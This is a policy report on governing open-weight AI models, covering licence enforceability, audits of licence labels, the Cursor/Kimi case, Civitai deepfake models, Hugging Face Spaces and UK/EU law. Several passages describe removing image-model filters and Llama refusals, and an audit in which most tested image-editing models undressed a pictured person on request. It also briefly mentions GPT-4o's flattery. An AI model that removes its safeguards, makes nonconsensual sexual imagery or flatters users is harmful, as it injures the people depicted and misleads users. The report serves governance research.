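If developers have no copyright in the weights, they must rely mainly on contracts, which bind only the people who made them. Suppose Ana downloads an early Gemma model and accepts Google's terms. She fine-tunes it to write harassing messages and posts the result without Google's terms. Ben then downloads and uses Ana's model. Ana has broken her agreement with Google, but Google may have no contract with Ben.

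Google tried to prevent this by treating anyone who uses Gemma as having accepted its terms, and by requiring Ana to pass the restrictions on. But if Ana doesn't, Google would have to persuade a court that Ben agreed to terms nobody had shown him. Henderson and Lemley report that researchers regularly re-upload models and derivatives under different licences. Courts have sometimes enforced a restriction on a physical object or software against its next owner. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would do so for weights, because there is probably no property right to attach the restriction to.

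Google might also have trouble enforcing its licence against Ana. Federal copyright law overrides state laws that create equivalent rights, a rule called preemption, and contract law is state law. A company may therefore be unable to use a contract to forbid copying something if it has no copyright in it. American courts disagree about how broadly the rule applies to contracts. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit enforced a term that barred commercial use of a database. In 2022 the Second Circuit refused to let Genius, a website that displays song lyrics it does not own, enforce its terms against Google for copying the lyrics.

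A 2024 decision in California went further. The social network X sued Bright Data, which collected and sold public posts from the site, for breaking its terms of use. Judge William Alsup ruled that X was trying to set up "its own private copyright system" over material that belonged to its users or to nobody. Enforcing the terms would have overridden fair use, which lets people copy protected works for some purposes, and restricted the use of material that Congress had left free. Google's terms and both of NVIDIA's own licences send disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, which is in Alsup's federal district. Other judges there would not have to follow the decision, but it is unfavourable to both companies.

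Courts are more likely to enforce restrictions on harmful use than restrictions on competition. Henderson and Lemley point out that a ban on impersonating real people protects privacy and reputation, which copyright law does not cover. Alsup himself said that copyright law should not override state privacy laws. A rule against training a rival model on a developer's output is much closer to a copyright, and Henderson and Lemley expect courts to be least willing to enforce it. Courts might enforce a specific ban, such as one on making sexual images of real people, but not a vague duty to act responsibly.

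Other laws give developers little help. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the federal law against hacking merely by misusing a computer system they are allowed to enter. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning covers someone who downloads an image model, switches off its filter for sexual content and makes abusive pictures, because the developer handed over the whole model. The Copyright Office has taken the view that getting around a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention under section 1201. Trade secret law cannot protect weights that anyone may download, because they are no longer secret.

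### Damages and the missing lawsuits

A developer that overcame these obstacles would still need a useful remedy. Courts normally award damages for the loss that a breach of contract causes the other party. If Ana uses Gemma to harass someone, the victim suffers most of the harm, and Google would struggle to quantify its own loss. Google could ask a court to order Ana to stop, but the order would not bind Ben or anyone else with a copy.

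When Henderson and Lemley published their article in 2025, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce restrictions on harmful use. Developers had had opportunities to do so. For example, the licences for Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models, prohibit uses such as harassment, but people had openly used the models to make sexual images of others without consent. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued companies behind websites that offered such images, some of them made with altered open models. The city relied on California's law against unfair business practices, not on a model licence, and the models' developers took no part in the case.

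Meta came closer to enforcement in 2023, when it demanded that unofficial sites take down copies of its first Llama model. It gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest its demands.

Henderson and Lemley suspect that developers are reluctant to sue because they fear what a court might decide. They doubt that the expense explains much, since several of these developers are among the largest companies in the world. A loss could establish that licences like theirs are worthless. Winning might be worse, because AI companies collect training data from websites whose terms increasingly forbid it. A developer that persuaded a court to enforce terms posted on a web page would give those websites a precedent to use against it.

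### What use restrictions can do without a court

Someone can accept much of this and still support use restrictions. In 2024, Daniel McDuff and colleagues argued for standard clauses that developers could adapt to their models, and for software to help people apply them. Meta told the American government the same year that its policy for Llama 2 banned specific high-risk uses, and described the ban as part of releasing models responsibly.

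A licence clause can forbid uses that no safeguard can detect, such as generating a fraudulent email that could be word for word the same as an honest one. Henderson and Lemley also found that models would give medical, financial and legal advice, which their developers had restricted only in the licence.

Clauses also give notice. A company that has received a list of forbidden uses can't easily plead ignorance, and its lawyers will probably ask about the list before it launches a product. Henderson and Lemley agree that a business may obey a doubtful clause to avoid a long lawsuit, even one it would probably win. They have personally seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. Such threats work on firms that can be found and have something to lose. A firm that wants investment or a buyer has a further reason to comply.

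Some people obey licences out of conscience or professional habit. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel bound even by legally unenforceable contracts. Machine-learning researchers seem to take model licences seriously, and some have described breaking a ban on training rival models as "stealing". One Google researcher reportedly resigned because he believed colleagues were training a model on ChatGPT's output.

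Licences may also deter conscientious researchers while people who mean harm carry on. A researcher who wants to measure how easily Llama's refusals can be removed has to remove them, which the Llama 3.2 policy forbids, with no exception for good-faith research. Some restrictions may also prevent useful work, as a blanket ban on medical diagnosis would. And officials who believe that licences prevent misuse may put off passing laws that could. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid, because a statute binds everyone and its enforcement does not depend on a company's willingness to sue. But they concede that developers can forbid some things, such as certain kinds of hate speech, that the American constitution prevents lawmakers from banning.

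California has combined the two approaches. Its AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to put hidden labels in AI-made content and to oblige their licensees to keep the labelling working. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the Act then requires the licensee to stop using the system. The revocation therefore has a basis in statute, whatever the status of the weights under copyright law. However, the developer still has to find out that the labelling has been disabled, and it is unclear how it could revoke a licence that it had promised was irrevocable.

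### Rights that belong to songwriters and photographers

Even if developers have no copyright in their weights, other people may have rights in what the weights contain, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data closely enough to reproduce them. On 31 July 2026 a court in Munich ruled on this in GEMA's case against Suno. GEMA collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, and Suno is an American company whose hosted service generates music.

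The law firm Reed Smith (2026) explains that Suno trained its models on recordings of six well-known songs without a licence. GEMA entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, sometimes more than a hundred times, and got back music in which the originals were recognisable. Suno argued that its weights held only patterns learned from the music. The court found that some versions of the model contained the songs in reproducible form, and that storing those versions on servers in Germany itself made infringing copies. It held Suno, not the people who typed the prompts, responsible for the output, and largely granted GEMA's requests for an order to stop, for information and for a declaration that Suno owed damages.

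Suno may appeal, and an appeal in GEMA's similar case against OpenAI was still pending at the time of the judgment. The court also did not have to consider downloads, because Suno keeps its weights on servers. But if a model that has memorised a song counts as a copy of it, anyone who downloads the model in Germany may be making another copy, and a site that offers it may be distributing copies. The songwriters would not need a contract with the downloaders or the site, because copyright applies even to people who have not agreed to any terms. They could therefore have a stronger legal claim over the spread of a model than the company that trained it has.

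Permissive licences leave this risk to users. OpenMDW-1.1 makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the model. It also ends the licence of anyone who sues over copyright, but that would not deter a songwriter who has no wish to use the model.

The High Court in London reached a different result in November 2025, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, argued that Stability had brought infringing copies of its photographs into Britain by making Stable Diffusion's weights available for download there. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But she held that these weights were not, because they did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. The two courts may disagree less than their results suggest, since the Munich court had found that Suno's models did contain the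 songs. Getty obtained permission to appeal.

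## What audits found about licence terms on modified models

A use restriction can inform people who want to follow the rules even if no court ever enforces it, as long as it reaches them. Google's terms for early Gemma models required anyone who passed on a model to pass on the restrictions too. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often such terms persist by comparing the licences that people declare for original models, modified versions and the software built on them.

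Most of the evidence comes from two websites. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a licence for a model or dataset in a tag on its page. On GitHub, which hosts software in folders called repositories, developers usually include the licence as a separate file. Researchers can automatically collect very large numbers of these tags and files.

### From an original model to a derivative

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Uploaders often name the model they started from, so the researchers could link parent models to their derivatives. They compared licences across 320,065 of these links and found that the licence had changed in 14.98%.

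About 85% of derivatives had the same licence as their parent, but this overall rate doesn't show how often people kept more demanding terms. Apache 2.0 and MIT make up more than 60% of the licences reported on the site, and someone who modifies an Apache model has little reason to relabel it.

When people changed the licence on a modified model, they usually moved away from restrictions. Laufer and colleagues arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched the changes they saw, and 84% of the changes followed that order. Gemma's licence came first, and seven of the first eight were commercial or otherwise restrictive. The last eight were mostly permissive licences or copyleft ones, which let people modify and share a work if they share the result on the same terms.

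Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Carelessness could produce the same pattern. A parent model's page was about twice as long as its derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives had pages labelled as automatically generated. Some restrictions may disappear because a fine-tuning program generates a new page and nobody copies the old terms onto it.

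### From a model to an application

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from datasets through models to software. They gathered the descriptions of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models, then searched GitHub for Python programs that named any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". To exclude programs that mentioned a model only in a comment, they searched the code for any of about 11,000 commands that run a model. This left 136,375 repositories, whose licences they identified with a scanning program.

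The table groups licences by their main condition and gives the share of cases in which software kept the same kind of licence as its model.

| Licence on the model | Main condition | Kept in the software |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Keep the notices | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | Share modified versions on the same terms | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | No commercial use | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | A weaker form of copyleft | 1.7% |
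| Machine-learning | Often use restrictions that later users must also accept | 0.4% |

Permissive terms were also the most stable at the earlier step, where 82.8% of models kept a permissive licence from their dataset.

The same researchers counted a licence violation in 35.5% of the 362,424 connections between a model and a repository. That figure depends heavily on one legal reading. In 109,214 of the 128,568 violations, the model had a machine-learning licence and the software had a permissive one. They counted these as violations because machine-learning licences commonly require an application to include the original terms, even if the developer licenses their own code differently. Without this group, the violation rate would be about 5%. The rate was 3.2% under a compatibility table from a European Union licensing tool, but that table does not cover such terms properly.

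Complying with the terms would usually have been possible. For 86.4% of the violations, the researchers' software could suggest a licence that satisfied the model's conditions.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by much the same team, examined 232,270 complete chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. In the rest, permissive terms lasted from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, but each kind of licence with stronger conditions lasted less than 7% of the time.

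Machine-learning licences survived the step from model to application in 4.2% of cases. This is ten times the earlier figure, perhaps because the new sample included only models whose developers had declared their training data. From dataset to model, 55.8% survived. Copyleft licences showed the opposite pattern, with 0.9% surviving from dataset to model and 39% from model to application. The researchers point out that software developers have had tools for tracking copyleft for decades but have nothing similar for use restrictions.

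### How a ban on sexual content disappears

None of these audits published the full history of any one restriction, but their results are enough to trace one through a typical chain of modified models. Google forbids using early Gemma models for sexually explicit content, such as sexual chatbots.

A hobbyist might fine-tune Gemma to write romantic fiction, upload the result to Hugging Face and tag it Apache 2.0. Laufer and colleagues found that people who replaced the Gemma licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's ban on sexual content.

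A programmer then uses the hobbyist's model in a companion app and publishes the code under the MIT licence. An audit that compared only the app with the model would find a permissive licence on both and record no violation.

Even if the hobbyist had kept Gemma's label, the ban would probably have disappeared one step later. StarCoder, a model that writes code, also has a licence with use restrictions. In their 2026 audit of labels, Jewitt and colleagues found that 314 of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a licence had dropped StarCoder's terms.

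### What a missing label proves

These audits measured licence labels and did not check what the applications did. An app that dropped Gemma's terms may only sort invoices, so the 0.4% figure doesn't mean that the developers of the other 99.6% of repositories used a model in a forbidden way. An app that kept the terms may still break them, for example by running a sexual chatbot.

Some of these developers may not have broken the duty to pass on the terms either. A repository often contains only the developer's own code and the name of a model, which the program downloads from Hugging Face when someone runs it. In that case the developer may not have distributed any weights, and the user gets them from a page that may still have the original licence. The audits probably include many such repositories, because they searched for code that names a model. A developer may also have private permission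 that no public file records.

A wrong licence label doesn't cancel the owner's rights. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated with an MIT licence label that the books' owners had never agreed to. A Danish rights group forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023. Anthropic, which had trained on Books3 according to the 2026 audit, later paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026. However, the authors clearly held copyright in their books, while a developer may not hold copyright in its model's weights.

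Even correctly labelled models often lack the licence text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) built 124,278 chains linking datasets, models and applications, then selected those in which all three had MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD labels. People who pass on work under these licences must include the full licence text and any copyright notice. Of the 4,077 models in this group, 95.8% lacked the full text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice. Among the applications, 74.2% had both.

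Large organisations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets checked from 15 of the most followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven had both the licence text and the notice. Intel included the licence text most often, in 20% of its items, and twelve organisations never included it. When a model had both documents, the application included the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 cases, or 5.75%.

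Missing documents leave users unsure what they are allowed to do. Nobody gains much by deleting a copyright notice from a model that is free to use, so most of these losses must come from ignorance or neglect. The same habits could also explain much of the loss of use restrictions, even if few people set out to evade them.

Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half had no licence listed. They trained a program to predict the missing entries from each model's technical settings and tags. With the predictions included, the share of licence patterns containing a conflict rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. Complete licence fields would probably show a similar share of conflicts, but the program predicts the label an uploader would have chosen,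 and that label could be wrong.

Both 2026 audits of licence labels cover less than their size suggests. The researchers could build a chain only for models that declare their training data, and only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do. They also looked for applications only in public code, so they missed most commercial products.

### Popular models with no restriction to lose

Many popular models have no use restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. It found permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0, on 61.4% of them and references to an acceptable use policy on only 21.2%. Google and NVIDIA moved to permissive terms that spring, so the permissive share may have grown since.

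Companies put their usage rules in different places. Meta includes a use policy in its Llama licences, and Google's pages for early Gemma models refer to its list of prohibited uses. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, has a usage policy on its website, but neither the model pages nor the licences mention it. Qwen accounted for 19.2% of the 500 models, nearly all of them under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache grants such broad rights that a separate policy can hardly limit them. Someone could read everything supplied with an unmodified Qwen model and still not know that Alibaba objects to certain uses.

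The Chinese developer DeepSeek has attached use restrictions to some of its own models. It releases its distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's output) under the MIT licence, but each is also covered by the terms of the model it started from. A user who reads only the MIT licence could miss another company's conditions.

### Cursor, Moonshot and Composer 2

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool of the same name, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Yuskeselieva (2026) writes in *Beyond the source code* that an independent developer found the connection within hours, in data that Cursor's servers sent to users. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits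 Moonshot employees who investigated the model with the discovery.

A Hacker News commenter quoted a condition in Kimi K2's licence that requires very large commercial products to show the model's name on their user interface. The later Kimi K2.5 has the same condition, which applies at 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained* puts Cursor's reported revenue at over 2 billion dollars a year, or about 167 million a month, which is more than eight times that threshold.

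Both companies responded on 20 March. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, wrote that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model, and that Cursor was following the licence. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. In the same statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, which runs models for others, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Dataconomy quoted Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, admitting it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog".

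Cursor has been open about the model's origin since then. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published the same month, names Kimi K2.5 and says Cursor chose it after testing candidates' coding knowledge and considering how efficiently they ran. Rush thanked the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a post on Cursor's website. Cursor also named the base model in its launch announcement for Composer 2.5 in May.

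Publicity therefore got Moonshot its credit in about a day, without a court. It is less certain that it also secured compliance with the licence. The condition applies to the product's interface, not to blog posts or technical reports, and neither company mentioned a display in the interface in its statement. Cursor may not have needed one, because a developer can offer a customer different terms from those it offers the public, and the arrangement through Fireworks may have included such terms. Yuskeselieva leaves the question open and thinks the companies probably settled it between themselves. If Cursor had permission all along, it was discourteous not to credit Moonshot at first, but it did not breach the licence.

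The circumstances also favoured Moonshot, because Cursor, unlike an anonymous user, had a reputation to protect and could satisfy its critics by adding a name. The discovery took some luck, because Cursor had left "kimi" in the model's internal name. Luck may matter less in future, because Yuskeselieva describes a method for judging whether one model derives from another using only its answers. In tests on more than 600 models, the method had 90 to 95% precision.

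None of the large audits could have caught this case. Cursor's customers use the model over the internet, so they never download the weights or see the licence that came with them, and there is no public repository to scan.

Moonshot may not keep its credit for long. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models Its Own Coding Tool* that Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, has told two US House committees it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. Cursor cited geopolitical risk, not the licence, as its reason.

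## Control by hosting sites, cloud companies and governments

Cursor credited Moonshot within about a day because it had customers and a reputation to protect. Many people who make sexual images of strangers have neither, and the developer of the model they use may never learn who they are. The website that offers the file, the companies that process the site's payments, the cloud company that rents out computers, and the state may still be able to restrict them. Image models are the best case to study because people have altered and shared them in large numbers since 2022.

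### Gates and stages before release

A developer can restrict who downloads its model weights. On Hugging Face, for example, it can require visitors to log in, accept terms and wait for approval. This lets the developer record who took a copy and turn people away, but anyone who downloads the file can then give it to others without the developer knowing. In early 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public file-sharing network.

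Gated access protects the weights only as long as every recipient keeps the file private. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients, 40% with fifty and over 99% with five hundred. Gating may prevent a leak for years if only a few laboratories have access, but if anyone with an email address can get access, it does little more than collect names and show people the terms.

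Releasing a model in stages delays the point at which this matters, because the developer can stop after a hosted trial or after giving the weights to selected outsiders. Testers or users could then discover a fault like GPT-4o's flattery while the developer can still withdraw the model.

A hosted trial is less useful for predicting tampering, because its users mostly use the model with its safeguards in place, whereas some people will remove them once the weights are published. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends setting a lower threshold for concern before an open release than before a hosted one, because the developer will have fewer ways to correct a mistake.

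Once the weights are public, a site can still take the file down, but this stops only later downloads from that site.

### Models of real people on Civitai

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, opened in November 2022. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted the models there that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", meaning they were for making pictures of a particular real person. By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. Uploaders applied the tag loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers.

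Four-fifths of these models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computing power than ordinary fine-tuning. A model stores its weights in large tables. If a table has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning may change all 16 million numbers in it. LoRA leaves the table unchanged and trains two thin ones, 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000, which multiply together to give a full-sized table of corrections. The thin tables contain 128,000 numbers, 0.8% as many. The result is a small file that a user adds to a general image model, such as Stable Diffusion, so that it can generate pictures of a particular person. Hawkins and colleagues found claims by uploaders and in tutorials that this could be done with as few as 20 pictures, in as little as 15 minutes, on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

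The researchers also read the names and descriptions of 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another family of open-weight image models. They judged that about 2,080 were for making deepfakes, realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these and Hugging Face 197. About 96% of the deepfake versions depicted women.

Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented. Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its pages, but not models that could make such pictures. Uploaders could therefore comply by choosing modest example images, and 14.5% of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy". Civitai enforced its ban on realistic depictions of children more strictly. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce such depictions, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised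 for child abuse imagery. Civitai therefore seems to have been able to keep out a type of model when it decided to.

The study measured supply and downloads, not use, and for ethical reasons the researchers didn't run the models.

### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

Civitai sold a currency called Buzz, which users spent on generating images or tipping the people who uploaded models. Tips for the celebrity models totaled only about 1,500 dollars, so the site had little to lose directly by giving them up. Losing card payments, however, would threaten all its sales of Buzz and memberships.

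Civitai first stopped people from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These concessions did not satisfy its card processor, and 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May 2025. That month Civitai banned models designed to depict real people, blaming pressure from payment companies and new laws in America and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. In July, pressure from payment companies also led a competitor, Tensor.Art, to "temporarily" restrict pornographic and celebrity models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* said this left uploaders with few easy places to go.

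Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used their list to trace more than 5,000 of these to Hugging Face by July. Volunteers had used software to copy models in batches during the short period Civitai gave uploaders before the deletion.

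The volunteers gave the copies names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Within weeks, this small group had also built a separate website where a visitor could enter a model's old name or address and get a link to the new copy. The website fixed the problem of search, which Biddle and colleagues had identified as a weak point of file-sharing networks.

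Their website also accepted a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents that is practically unique to that file. Hugging Face could have blocked exact copies of the deleted models if Civitai or the Zurich researchers had supplied the models' hashes. Uploaders could then have evaded the block by changing a single number in a file, which changes its hash.

For its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the models it had found, including one for making sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Hugging Face removed some but not all of the models, and did not ban the most active uploaders. A spokeswoman said the company's team was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and asked people to report it.

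404 Media found nothing in Hugging Face's policy that explicitly banned models of real people, but Hawkins and colleagues thought that such models probably broke the rule on consent. The policy is hard to apply partly because rules written for pictures don't fit models well. Gorwa and Veale (2023), who studied how three sites moderated models, observed that an AI system can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool. A moderator can decide whether a photograph is sexual by looking at it, but can learn little about a file called "Test model" without running it.

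### Whether removal reduced use

About one in ten of the deleted models turned up on Hugging Face within roughly two months, so the ban may have put most of them out of easy reach. But the volunteers may have saved the most popular models first, other copies may have been on sites that 404 Media did not search, and everyone who had already downloaded a model still had it.

None of these counts shows whether people made fewer images. When Civitai announced the ban, 404 Media expected it to hamper the making of such pornography "at least temporarily". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that systematic data on how common and how severe such harms are remain limited. A researcher could begin by comparing monthly downloads of the same 5,000 files before and after they moved. This would require Civitai's monthly records, because the site displays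 only lifetime totals.

Takedowns may have some effect. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the 34,439 celebrity models, and people downloaded them millions of times. Most users apparently preferred a finished model to making their own, even though making one took only 20 photographs and 15 minutes. Takedowns inconvenience those users most. They do little to stop someone willing to make a model, and the figures would not include anyone who did so privately.

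Banning uploaders would have only a limited effect. The most active account had uploaded 975 celebrity models, less than 3% of the total, and about half of the accounts had uploaded just one.

### Apps that run on Hugging Face's computers

Hugging Face also hosts apps called Spaces, which let visitors use a model in a web browser. The company supplies the computers, so it can refuse requests or switch an app off at any time. People who use an open-weight model through a Space therefore depend on Hugging Face for that access, as they would depend on the host of any hosted model.

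The site made little visible use of this power when AI Forensics, a European non-profit, audited it in the summer of 2026. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and used a language model to check the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these checked the output for forbidden content, and none checked the request. They also gave nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain instruction to make the person topless, and seven of the models did so.

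They then put up their own image-editing apps, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests, of which 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests (83%) sought to undress or sexualise a person in an uploaded picture, and 6.7% involved a minor. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for such apps, because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. But the figure could also be too high, because someone who got an error might reword the request and try again. They did not record who sent each request, so they don't know how many people were involved.

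Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable public figures. Making a fake nude of a classmate with an editing app takes one photograph and no LoRA, so Civitai's ban on models of real people would not prevent it.

Hugging Face could test these apps before or after they open. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically checked whether Spaces could make nonconsensual sexual images, and found some that could. In a letter on 30 July, Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face what review and approval an image-editing app had to pass before the public could use it (US Congress Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

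### Offenders who avoid hosted models

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. In 2025 it identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13 in 2024, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). The report says open models remain "the tool of choice" for offenders making such material, because the models run privately, accept any request and have no effective moderation.

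In December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum. Some could reproduce the likenesses of known abuse victims, and others depicted child actors or young sports stars. Many offenders customise models with LoRAs, small files that are easy to share and work offline. The IWF therefore considers LoRAs highly resistant to removal.

The same analysts saw offenders warn each other against cloud services, and some forums banned members who tried to use them. The offenders feared that someone could use a provider's records to trace the activity to them. This is unusually direct evidence that a hosted service deters people because it can watch them, though these offenders seem to have turned to open weights instead of stopping.

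They were probably more cautious than most. Bouchaud and Semenzin say that people who make sexual images of others without consent typically use cloud services, which need no technical skill. The IWF also can't see models that people keep offline or exchange in encrypted messages. Videos may have increased more because video models improved than because the offenders changed, so the count alone doesn't show how much of the harm depends on open weights.

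### How much hardware a large model needs

Image models fit on home computers, but the largest text models do not. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, takes up 1,000 GB. Nvidia's H200 processor has 141 GB of memory, so the model needs eight of them, which leaves 128 GB for the conversation and other working data. Few people own such a machine, so many users rent one from a cloud company or pay another company to run the model for them.

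A company that runs the model has the same powers as any provider of a hosted model. A company that only rents out the machine knows who is paying and can close the account, but it usually doesn't inspect what its customers compute, so it may depend on complaints to learn of misuse.

Even a company that handles the prompts may not act against harmful images until outsiders investigate. Civitai's image generator, for example, ran through a company called OctoML, on Amazon's servers. 404 Media found that OctoML executives had said some of the images the company was making for Civitai "could be categorized as child pornography". Civitai and OctoML introduced stronger measures after the investigation.

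Compression makes users less dependent on such companies. At 4 bits per weight, the trillion-parameter model takes up 500 GB and fits on four H200s. PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers, has compressed a 27-billion-parameter model much further. That model normally takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports that the smallest version takes up 3.9 GB, because each weight has only two possible values. It runs on an iPhone 17 Pro Max at about 11 tokens per second. In PrismML's tests, it kept 90% of the original's performance, with larger losses in understanding images, following instructions and using tools.

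If the same compression worked on a trillion-parameter model, it would take up about 144 GB, just over the memory of one H200. This figure is only a calculation, and a model compressed this far might lose the abilities that made it worth misusing. Fine-tuning generally takes more memory than running a model, so people will probably still need to rent machines to tamper with the largest models after they can run them on their own hardware. But once one group publishes altered weights, others can compress them.

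### Criminal law on models and the people who keep them

A state can punish people for having a file, even if they got it from a stranger and never agreed to a licence. For example, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "CSA image-generator", meaning a thing made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the definition can include a LoRA. The maximum sentence is five years. Neighbouring sections create matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland.

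The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse imagery and will not criminalise AI developers. The offence doesn't cover a general image model merely because someone could misuse it. The factsheet mentions a web page that linked to models of 128 named victims. A hosting site is exempt if it did not know what a user had uploaded and promptly removes the file once it finds out, so it has a strong reason to act on every credible report.

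Police still have to find the file. The Act also lets border officers make a traveller unlock their devices for a scan if the officers reasonably suspect the traveller of carrying abuse material. But the scan detects only images already in a police database, so it would presumably miss an AI model.

British law is less strict about tools that make fake intimate images of adults. The Act, which became law on 29 April according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page, makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer such a tool, but not to possess one. Using one can still be a crime, because it has been an offence since 6 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026), to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to do so.

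The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. A regulation published on 24 July 2026 amended it to add two prohibitions that apply from 2 December, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. The European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement says that providers may not put a system without adequate technical safeguards on the EU market if it can make child abuse material, or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The law also forbids deployers, the organisations and people who use a system, from using one for these purposes.

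| Rule | Making or supplying a tool | Keeping a copy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, child abuse images | A crime | A crime | Not yet in force in late August 2026 |
| UK, fake intimate images of adults | A crime | Not covered | Probably in force |
| EU AI Act, both kinds of image | Providers need adequate safeguards | Not covered, but deployers may not use it for this purpose | Applies from 2 December 2026 |

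The second row includes "probably" because a table by the law firm DWF lists image generators among the intimate-image changes already in force but does not name the section.

The rule's effect on open weights depends heavily on what the EU counts as an adequate safeguard. If a safeguard must survive fine-tuning, few open image models are likely to qualify. If it only has to work at release, the rule will apply to careless developers but not to people who later remove the safeguard. As passed in 2024, the AI Act also excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer, so someone making images at home may have to be prosecuted under national law instead.

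The IWF reported in early 2026 that the EU was also negotiating a directive that would make it a crime to create, fine-tune, possess or distribute models designed to generate child abuse imagery. The United States had no federal law specifically against such models. One US district court had held that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated abuse images, which would make a British-style ban on possessing the tools harder to defend in the United States.

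The British age ratings for UMD films, which Tech Monitor mentioned, applied to shops regardless of what Sony wanted, but not to someone watching a disc at home. Britain's ban on possessing an AI model for making abuse images goes further, because it applies to anyone who has the file.

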